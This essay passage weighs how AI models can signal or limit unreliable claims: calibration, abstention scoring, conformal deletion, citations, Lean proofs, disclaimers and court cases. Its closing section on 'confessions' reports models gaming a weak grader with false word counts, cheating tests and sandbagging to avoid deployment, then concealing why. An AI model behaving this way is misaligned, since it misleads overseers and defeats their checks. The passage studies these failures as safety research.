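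*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared probes with stated percentages in five open models. Probes that read the activations after the model had answered had a higher AUROC than the stated percentages, by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic, and a lower ECE, by 0.17, 0.06 and 0.18 respectively. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because Kale trained them on marked answers from the same question sets, while the models had no such practice at stating percentages. Still, the activations clearly held information about correctness that the models did not state.

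The gap between the confidence a model states and what probes can detect is especially wide in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, while probes on the same questions reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

*Not One Belief* (2026) describes two studies that suggest why the two sources differ. Miao and Ungar found that the activation pattern that predicts accuracy is almost unrelated to the one behind the stated percentage. Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later choose to give or withhold its answer than of whether the answer was correct. A stated percentage may therefore partly measure how ready the model is to answer.

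It is less clear how far a probe can be trusted on unfamiliar material. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia, using activations from before the model wrote anything. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than stated percentages. But *Not One Belief* also cites work in which truth signals carried over poorly from one dataset to another. Anyone who wants a probe for historical explanations would have to train it on claims already marked right or wrong, with no guarantee that it would work on others.

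### Phrases in place of percentages

In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI preferred phrases such as "I think" to percentages, and such phrases read more naturally. They would serve the same purpose as percentages if each one stood for a stable probability that the reader understood.

People don't agree on what words for uncertainty mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The researchers also had six commercial models answer the same trivia questions while playing different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss. The role changed whether the models expressed uncertainty in words, numbers or both, and how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy.

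Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the probabilities that people and GPT-4o express with the same phrases. They took average human values for 115 phrases from earlier research, then worked out which values would best predict whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right, given the phrases it had used. "Very likely" came out at 36% for GPT-4o and 85% for people, and "almost certain" at 68% and 92%. Other phrases matched well, including "sure", at 84% and 83%. The fitted value for plain "likely" was 0%, which may reflect the fitting method or a shortage of examples more than GPT-4o's use of the word. GPT-4o is also an old model now. But a reader who took its "very likely" at face value would have relied on it far too much.

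A private vocabulary could still be useful if the model applied it consistently, because software could translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how many new answers did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged the internal confidence behind each phrase. Within a single dataset, these averages predicted the confidence behind new uses of the phrase with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points. On a different dataset, the error rose to 12 to 29 points.

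The phrases also differed little from one another. Most models appeared to rank them in much the same order from task to task largely because sentences with no hedge counted as one of the phrases. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but very little from whether it chose "probably" or "I think". Liu and Cohan measure internal confidence by a form of agreement among answers, so their results concern how consistently models use the phrases more than whether the answers are true.

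On this evidence, anyone who wants a single signal of confidence does better to ask for a percentage.

### Calibration needs an answer key

Every formula above contains $y$, the record of whether the claim was true, which someone has to supply. According to Artificial Analysis' page on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a widely used test, each question has a known solution that is unambiguous and easy to verify. The trivia, portraits and financial documents in the studies above also came with answers. So all this evidence about calibration concerns claims that a grader could have checked.

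Good calibration on claims that can be checked might carry over to claims that can't, and there is some sign that it carries over between tests. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training for calibration cut one version of the expected calibration error (ECE) from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those in the training set, and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on other kinds. The proportional improvement was nearly as large on the other kinds, though the remaining error was almost twice as high. Both sets of questions had answer keys, however, so the result is not direct evidence about claims that can't be checked.

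In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed unclear problems and those already settled, 87 remained. The model's probabilities for these averaged 62%, but it settled 10%.

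The model's probabilities still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled three of the eight problems it had rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it had rated below 60%. Asking the model to choose its own problems probably made its overconfidence look worse, because it would tend to pick problems where it had overestimated its chances. The model was also predicting whether it would succeed at a task, which may be harder than judging whether a finished claim is true. Even so, Khaitan and colleagues could measure the error only because a proof checker could confirm the solutions.

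Historians have no program that can check the claim that Prohibition failed mainly because there were too few agents to enforce it. The assistant can mark the claim 80%, but nobody can test that figure by collecting a hundred explanations marked 80% and counting how many are true.

If a developer used graders' verdicts in place of the truth, the assistant's percentages would estimate how likely graders are to accept a claim, rather than how likely it is to be true. Suppose half of an assistant's historical explanations are true, and its graders accept 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones, or 65% overall. A model trained to predict their verdicts could give every explanation a probability of 65% and look perfectly calibrated on any test marked by the same graders, even though only half of the explanations were true.

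## The case for making claims checkable or leaving them out

A percentage and a provenance flag both leave the checking to the reader. Someone who learns that graders of drug-interaction claims were often wrong still has to find and read the official label for diazepam. If a thousand people ask the same question, each of them has to do this, even though an assistant with a search tool could find the label in seconds and quote the relevant line. On this view, the assistant should verify a claim before stating it, give the reader a quick way to verify it, or leave it out.

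The argument depends on how much effort checking takes. The date of Prohibition had a 98% probability of being correct. If a mistake would be ten times as bad as the effort of looking the date up, the expected loss from trusting it is only a fifth of that effort, so the reader should trust it. But if a lookup takes the assistant only a hundredth of the reader's effort, the assistant should check the date anyway.

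### Answering less often

Selective prediction, or answering only above a confidence threshold, is the simplest way to leave things out. It reduces coverage, the share of questions or claims on which the system does not abstain. Assistant A, from the invented example in the previous section, made 50 claims about dates at 90% confidence and offered 50 historical explanations at 60%, and both percentages were accurate. A threshold would have these effects:

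| Threshold | Coverage | False claims shown | Error rate among claims shown | True claims left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 25 | 25% | 0 |
| 75% | 50% | 5 | 10% | 30 |
| 95% | 0% | 0 | No claims shown | 75 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removes 20 false claims and 30 true ones, and no explanations remain. Assistant B can't make this tradeoff because it stated 75% confidence for every claim, so any threshold keeps all of them or none. Selective prediction works only if true claims tend to get higher confidence than false ones, which may no longer be the case on unfamiliar data.

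Developers can also build a threshold into the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the chosen threshold. If the model has confidence $c$ in its answer, its expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering is better than abstaining, which scores 0, only if its expected score is greater than 0. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $c(1-t) > (1-c)t$. The term $-ct$ appears on both sides, so the condition reduces to $c > t$. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points.

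When wrong answers carry no penalty, $t$ is 0, and any guess that might be right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. The researchers recommend changing how the main benchmarks are scored and stating the threshold $t$ in the instructions. They argue that adding more tests of hallucination (confident false statements) would do little while the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing.

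OpenAI's post about the paper shows how much the scoring rule matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the company's older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy alone. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so abstaining made it less harmful but not dependable.

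Some newer tests do penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a model does best by answering only when it is more than 50% confident. At launch, only three models scored above zero on a scale from −100 to 100, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 because it answered more questions correctly, but it still rarely abstained, and gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it did not get right. Newer models have since replaced these, but the result shows why an overall score should be reported with the abstention rate.

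The right confidence threshold for including a claim also depends on what is at stake for the reader. A 75% threshold might be sensible for a pub quiz but reckless for a drug dose, and the assistant often can't tell which the reader has in mind. If it gives a percentage instead of omitting the claim, readers can apply their own threshold rather than the assistant's.

### Deleting claims until the rest are safe

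Most answers contain many claims, and abstaining from the whole answer because one sentence is doubtful would waste the rest. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, choose which claims to delete so that the remaining answer meets a target error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied them to language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their method works roughly as follows:

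1. Software splits each of $n$ sample answers into separate claims and gives every claim a confidence score.
2. People mark each claim as true or false.
3. For each sample answer, the software records the highest score that any false claim received. A cut-off at that score would remove all the false claims from that answer.
4. The software sorts these $n$ scores from lowest to highest and, for a target error rate of $\alpha$, takes the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
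5. In every new answer, the software deletes all claims that score no higher than this cut-off.

With 99 sample answers and a target error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.82, deleting every claim scored at or below 0.82 would leave at least 90 of the 99 sample answers with no false claims. A new question from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that its shortened answer contains no false claims is at least 90%.

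The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are uncalibrated or poor. Poor scores only make the method delete more. If a model gives its false claims the highest scores, the method sets the cut-off so high that it deletes almost everything, and an empty answer counts as having no errors. Mohri and Hashimoto report guaranteeing 80–90% correctness while keeping most of the original text.

The guarantee holds only if the people who mark the sample answers can tell true claims from false ones, and if those answers resemble the ones readers will later ask for. This is easy to arrange for dates. For historical explanations, the method would guarantee only that the people marking the samples would probably accept the remaining claims.

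The 90% is also an average. Suppose nine-tenths of the questions are about dates and one-tenth are about historical explanations. The method would meet its target if 98% of the shortened answers about dates were free of errors but only 18% of those about explanations were. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) identifies this problem and adapts the technique so that the guarantee can hold within chosen groups of questions. This requires enough labelled examples in each group, so someone still has to label the types of claims that are hardest to label.

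### Giving the reader something to check

An assistant can look for evidence for a doubtful claim instead of deleting it. In retrieval, a search system finds passages related to the question and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. The model can then cite the passage behind each claim, so the reader can compare the claim with its source instead of researching the subject.

Someone still has to compare the claim with the cited passage, because the passage may not support it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people compare the answers of four early AI search engines with the pages they cited. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Those systems are long out of date, but a mismatch is still possible, and citations may raise readers' trust even when nobody opens them.

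One reason for mismatches is that a model may answer from what it learned in pretraining and pay too little attention to the passages it was given. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to prevent this by replacing the names of people, places and other entities in the pretraining text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". The models could still learn how sentences and arguments work, but had little chance to learn facts about specific people or places. For comparison, the researchers trained identical models on the original text.

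Without a supplied passage, the models trained on placeholders did little better than chance on factual questions. With passages from Wikipedia, a 1.7-billion-parameter version beat its ordinary counterpart on three tests by about 5 to 11 percentage points. It also abstained more often, on 17–20% of questions compared with 10–13% for the ordinary model. When the search missed the passage containing the answer, the placeholder model's score on one measure fell from 89.4 to 62.7, while the ordinary model's fell further, from 86.1 to 54.3.

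These models are tiny by current standards, and Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned them for each test. Still, the experiment suggests that developers can train a model to depend on evidence that a reader can inspect. Such a model would need fewer provenance flags because its claims would rest mainly on the supplied passages rather than unchecked memory. However, it would have almost no knowledge to fall back on when its search failed.

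A long piece of reasoning may have no passage to cite, so the reader has to follow the steps. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note that even experts often find AI-generated solutions hard to verify. They describe a training method by Kirchner and colleagues that rewards a strong model, the prover, for solutions that a weaker model or a person can check accurately. Another version of the prover learns to write wrong but convincing solutions, which gives the weaker model practice at catching them. The method aims to make solutions easier to check, whereas Wen and colleagues found that the model's wrong programs became harder to read in their programming task.

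A solution may be harder to check than it looks. A judge can reject a flawed argument for a bad reason, miss the actual error, and then be persuaded by the next argument that contains it. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies have recorded only whether the verdict was right. To allow a stricter test, they assembled long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science and programming, with expert notes on where the flawed ones go wrong.

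### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking is strongest in mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that the work is left to software. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows.

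A release of AI-written mathematics in October 2026 showed how this kind of checking can help readers. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in a public repository, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

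Mathematicians could not read 722 research papers in a week, so they needed to know which ones a computer had already checked. OpenAI announced that it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes the repository's more specific introduction, which described the manuscripts as being at different stages of verification and warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". This was close to a provenance flag because the warning applied only to the papers without Lean code.

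Readers had to look further to find out which papers those were. The repository had notes on the Lean code, numbered by family (a group of papers on related results). *OpenAI Math Collection* made the notes easier to use by putting a "Lean" badge beside each family that had some code. The family on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, has one badge but several papers, each with its own theorem, so the badge alone doesn't show which theorems the code covers.

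OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, notes that none of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

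The withdrawals fit the warning, but they are weak statistical evidence that the papers with code were more reliable. All three trace back to one error, and about 55% of the papers had no code, so an error placed at random would more likely than not have landed among those. The better reason to trust the formalised results is that a complete formal proof cannot pass Lean's checker if a wrong sign makes one of its steps fail, unless the checker itself is faulty. Xena mentions one such fault, which Lean's developers had to deal with in 2026.

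#### What the proof code covered

Counts of the checked papers vary. Xena reports that about 45% had some Lean code, Leech and colleagues say that 42% had a complete certificate of correctness, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports formal proofs for about a third of the results. The figures may differ partly because the sources counted different things, since a paper can have Lean code without a checked proof of its main result.

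Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about 13% of the time, and a "Lean" badge would have made that mistake more likely.

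Even when the code proves a theorem with the right name, someone has to confirm that it is the right theorem. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the version in the example is false because $a = b = c = 0$ is a solution. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. But a different mistake could produce a statement that is true and much easier to prove than the intended one.

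How hard this is to rule out depends on the theorem. One of the manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. Leech and colleagues point out that the result's formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition. An expert can read those nine lines in minutes and let the computer check the 199-page proof. By contrast, the classification of finite simple groups, which the start-up Axiom Math formalised in November 2026, has a statement that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked all of them.

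Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, many of the papers still had not been systematically tested, according to Xena, although the post gives no reason to expect failures. Readers must also run the code, which can require more than a laptop. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines exhausted an ordinary machine's memory. The author could compile them only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

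The time needed for formal proof is falling quickly. That proof took a group of AI agents 11 days in September 2026, and Quanta Magazine reports that by November Anthropic could do the same work in 30 hours. While formalising the classification, Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers that human referees had presumably read. So in mathematics, an assistant may soon be able to check most of what it proves before a reader sees it.

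If OpenAI had adopted the stricter policy in October and published only the manuscripts with Lean code, it would have avoided the withdrawals. It would also have held back about 400 manuscripts, of which it had withdrawn only three by mid-November. Mathematicians would have had to wait for results that, with the repository's warning, they could already study, criticise and use at their own risk.

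### What leaving claims out costs

Mathematicians can at least expect a correct proof to pass a checker eventually, but many of the questions people bring to an assistant have answers that can't be checked in time to be useful, or at all. A forecast that a new alcohol tax will reduce drinking by 2030 becomes checkable in 2030, which is too late for someone voting on the tax now. No later event will settle why Prohibition failed. Advice to take one job over another depends on what the person wants from life, and nobody will see how the other job would have turned out.

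An assistant can often make part of such an answer checkable. For Prohibition, it could give the number of agents and the enforcement budget, with a source for each, and leave out the claim that a shortage of agents was the main cause of the failure. But the person preparing the school talk wanted to know why Prohibition failed, and would have to work out the cause alone, probably knowing less than the assistant does.

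Another option is to attribute the explanation to a historian and cite the book. This replaces an uncheckable claim about history with a claim about what the historian wrote, which the reader can quickly confirm without learning whether the historian is right. Since somebody has defended almost every view of Prohibition in print, requiring a citation for every claim would do little to stop an assistant from presenting a poor explanation.

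Leaving the explanation out would be the right choice if a wrong one did great harm and the reader could manage without any, but often the reader can't. Someone with two job offers has to pick one whether or not the assistant comments, and advice that is right 60% of the time may be better than what they would choose alone. Advice with the same accuracy would be a poor basis for stopping a medicine, and in that case the person could ask a doctor instead.

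Omission can also be hard to notice. The answer about alcohol still reads smoothly without its last sentence, and the person giving the talk may not realise that it no longer explains why Prohibition failed. The assistant could add that it left out an explanation because it had no reliable way to check one. The reader would then learn about as much as they would from a provenance flag, but would not get the explanation.

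## The case for general notices to users and detailed reports to developers

Readers who see a provenance flag learn about a weakness in training that they can't fix. Someone preparing a school talk can look up the label for diazepam, but only the developer can hire pharmacists to grade the next model's answers about drugs. One response is to give users a short standing notice that the assistant makes mistakes, and to give the people who run the training detailed reports on where its oversight is weak. The two proposals often go together, though a developer could adopt either alone.

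### One notice for every answer

The simplest argument for a blanket disclaimer is that it is short. A reader needs to read it only once, whereas flags add words to every answer that needs them. Flags also need explaining, because most people have never heard of graders and would not know what to do if they learned that graders were often wrong.

A uniform notice covers every claim, so it doesn't depend on the developer sorting claims correctly, either. With specific flags, if a developer wrongly classes obscure dates as reliably checked, a reader who is used to flags may take the missing flag on a false date as a sign of approval.

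ChatGPT has used a standing notice alongside the model's own warnings. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) mentions a general disclaimer that asks users to check important facts and "is independent of model responses". Under the same document, when the topic is legal, medical or financial, the assistant should also "equip the user with information without providing definitive advice" of the kind best left to a licensed professional. It should include "a concise disclaimer" that states it is not a professional in the field, recommends qualified help when appropriate, or does both.

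OpenAI's examples show that it wanted little warning. When a user asks about getting dizzy on standing up, a good answer gives the likely cause, a drop in blood pressure, and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. A bare diagnosis breaks the rule, and so does answering a question about buying a stock only by stating that the assistant is not a licensed adviser. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models could explicitly override the rule. The rule predates the reorganisation of October 2026, so the current wording may differ.

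These warnings are more selective than a blanket disclaimer because they appear only on certain subjects. But they don't distinguish one medical claim from another, and the stated reason is that the assistant has no licence, which would be true even if pharmacists had graded every answer.

### Fewer medical disclaimers

Warnings that a model writes can also disappear from one version to the next. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, asked each question three times, and searched the answers for disclaimers such as "I am an AI". Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, and in an average of 12.4% of answers from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

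The warnings were also spread unevenly across subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Across all models and years, drug questions had the lowest rate of the five subjects, at 2.5%. A person asking about diazepam and alcohol would therefore have been among the least likely to see a warning. This supports the argument for uniformity, since a notice in the interface appears whatever the model writes.

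Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Weighting the four 2025 models equally reproduces the 0.97% reported for questions but gives about 10% for images, which would still be a decline, though a much smaller one.

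The study defined disclaimers narrowly. A recommendation to see a doctor did not count, so OpenAI's own model answer about dizziness would have been recorded as having none. The researchers also reached the models through programming interfaces, so they did not capture the standing notice that users saw on ChatGPT's website. The figures therefore measure how often answers included a statement that the model was not a doctor, and they leave out other kinds of caution.

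*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a later test of chatbots on low back pain, found far more warnings. Of the answers to text questions, 82.8% had a disclaimer, including all of those from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On questions with images, the share was 28%, and those two models gave none. The two studies may not count the same phrases as disclaimers, so the higher figure doesn't establish that developers reversed the decline.

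It is also unclear why the warnings became rarer. Sharma and colleagues found that models which read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, but the researchers could not see what developers had changed. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests a commercial motive, because people worry less about errors and use the product more without the warnings.

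### What courts have made of the warnings

Developers have a legal reason to keep a general notice. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) describes the case. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The answer falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made this up, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

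The court decided the case without a trial, on three separate grounds:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things and had seen repeated disclaimers, and the lawsuit was newer than the material the model had learned from.
2. Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault. There was no evidence that it had taken less care than a reasonable publisher would. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The court counted OpenAI's warnings, together with its work to reduce errors, as evidence against malice.
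3. Walters admitted to having suffered no actual damage.

The warnings helped OpenAI on the first two grounds, but they were only part of the evidence on each. Goldman observes that if disclaimers were enough to defeat a defamation claim, such lawsuits would be pointless. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that the reasoning will last, because as people come to trust AI more, courts will find it harder to assume that a reasonable user thinks an answer might be fiction.

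In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Adams, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), refused to dismiss a claim over 22 statements by Google's AI, including invented accusations of sexual assault. Google relied on the Georgia ruling, *Walters*, and on its own disclaimers. Adams called *Walters* "inapposite" because that court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence. In the Delaware case nobody had yet established what Google's warning said, how prominent it was, or which users saw it. Adams left those questions for a later stage, so the decision doesn't settle how much a disclaimer protects a developer.

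In May 2026, a regional court in Munich addressed a related argument (LG München I, 2026). It ordered Google to stop showing AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, that linked two publishers to scams. Google's lawyers had argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a reader's ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally remove liability for making it. It also noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so the ruling leaves open how a warning beside the text would have affected the outcome. The court could grant this order without finding Google at fault, whereas fault was central in Georgia.

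*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a Berlin court held days after the Munich decision that users understand such overviews as summaries of other websites. The court did not treat them as Google's own commercial communication. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings do not directly conflict.

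### Would a specific flag help a developer in court?

None of these rulings considered a flag on a particular claim, so we can only infer its legal effect. If ChatGPT had marked the sentence about embezzlement with a note that no grader checked accusations against individuals, OpenAI could have argued that even a reader who knew nothing about AI had reason to doubt that sentence. A flag would also have supplied the hint of unreliability that the Munich court did not find.

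A verification record could hurt the developer on the question of what it knew. According to Adams, Walters lost on malice partly for lack of evidence "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" the output was probably false, and such a record might supply some of that evidence. If it showed that graders had accepted 40% of false accusations, a plaintiff's lawyer would ask why the assistant was still making accusations.

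Even so, knowing that a type of claim is weakly checked is different from knowing that one statement is false. The Georgia court refused to treat a publisher as negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. A developer with a detailed record would face more legal risk if it had also received a complaint about the specific statement at issue. Starbuck, the plaintiff in the Delaware case, says Google had notice of its AI's false statements before any of the 22 statements appeared, but the court did not know which statements, if any, the notices identified.

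Flags could also let a plaintiff harmed by an unflagged claim argue that the developer had implied it was checked. And if one large developer adopted flags, plaintiffs suing its competitors could cite them as evidence of the ordinary care a developer should take. Walters had offered no such evidence.

Most of the legal risk comes from the record, which a court could order the developer to produce whether or not users ever saw a flag. A developer that compiled the record and hid the results might look worse than one that disclosed them. A developer thinking only of lawsuits may be safest if it never measures its graders' errors, which is a reason not to let liability decide the matter.

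### Confessions

A report sent only to the developer can be much longer than a notice to users, and some false alarms are acceptable. One odd report about a drug answer means little, but an engineer who finds the same doubt in 300 of 1,000 such reports has a reason to examine the graders. The reports could also reveal weaknesses the developer has not recorded.

The closest published method is confessions, which OpenAI introduced in December 2025. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output in which the model reports on its own answer. Training works as follows:

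1. The model answers a request, and the usual graders score the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on.
2. A system message, an instruction that does not come from the user, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists the stated and implied instructions that its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
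5. That score affects only the confession. Admitting a fault never lowers the score for the answer, and hiding one never raises it.

The last step removes the usual penalty for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model should not learn to deceive the second grader too. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward on the task. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed half the time, but honesty earns more reward as long as the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the trick and the grader has only one thing to verify.

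OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting, on a task that required sentences with specified numbers of words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the grader increasingly accepted such answers. The same grader also graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. This result is the most relevant to the case against relying on users' notices alone, because the confession exposed a claim that the grader had failed to check.

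The main trial ran a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations the model did not confess to must be higher. For example, if the model had broken an instruction in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

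Most of the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. This is a serious limitation for factual claims. A model that cheats on a word count usually has evidence that it did so, but a model that has learned a false date from a thousand web pages has no evidence of an error to report. OpenAI also calls the work a proof of concept that used little computation and data.

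In January 2026, Barak and colleagues published further results from a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference because the model's reports were already mostly right. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report the misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective instead of saying it was unsure.

The result was the opposite in a test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model had read that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment, and after training it fully admitted to sandbagging in fewer of its confessions. In most of the cases that Barak and colleagues inspected, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit.

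They also compared confessions with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A monitoring program often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some tests. Many of these tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which confessions were not designed to report. More broadly, Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer the form's questions honestly and never mention a fault that nobody thought to ask about.

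The form covers instructions and uncertainties but has no question about how graders treated a type of claim. A developer could add one, but the grader of the confession would need a verification record to tell a true answer from a merely plausible one.

### Reporting compromised oversight

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 gives broader guidance. According to Mowshowitz's summary of a new section, the model should actively support human oversight and correction, make its actions easy to follow, flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight, and say when it disagrees with a decision.

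"Compromised oversight" most naturally suggests interference with a check, such as an agent switching off a log or altering a test. It could also cover a grader that rewards false word counts, because the model has evidence that the check is failing. Including a grader who had no medical training is a stretch, because that oversight was weak from the start and the developer chose it.

The request also depends on the model having evidence. An agent can see that somebody has disabled a log, but an assistant answering a question about diazepam can't observe the people who scored similar answers months earlier. The rule supports the general principle of reporting weak oversight to those responsible, but it isn't a request for provenance flags.

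### What the user still lacks

One objection to a blanket disclaimer is that it doesn't help a reader who has time to check only one claim decide which to check. The Munich court similarly reasoned that AI Overviews would lose much of their usefulness if users had to treat every summary as unreliable and check all the links.

Detailed reports don't fill this gap, because the user never sees them. Suppose the developer learns on Monday that its graders were bad at judging drug interactions. It hires pharmacists and trains a better model, which comes out three months later. Someone who asks on Tuesday about taking diazepam with another drug still gets the old model and the same general notice. During those three months, the developer knows something that would help the user decide what to check.

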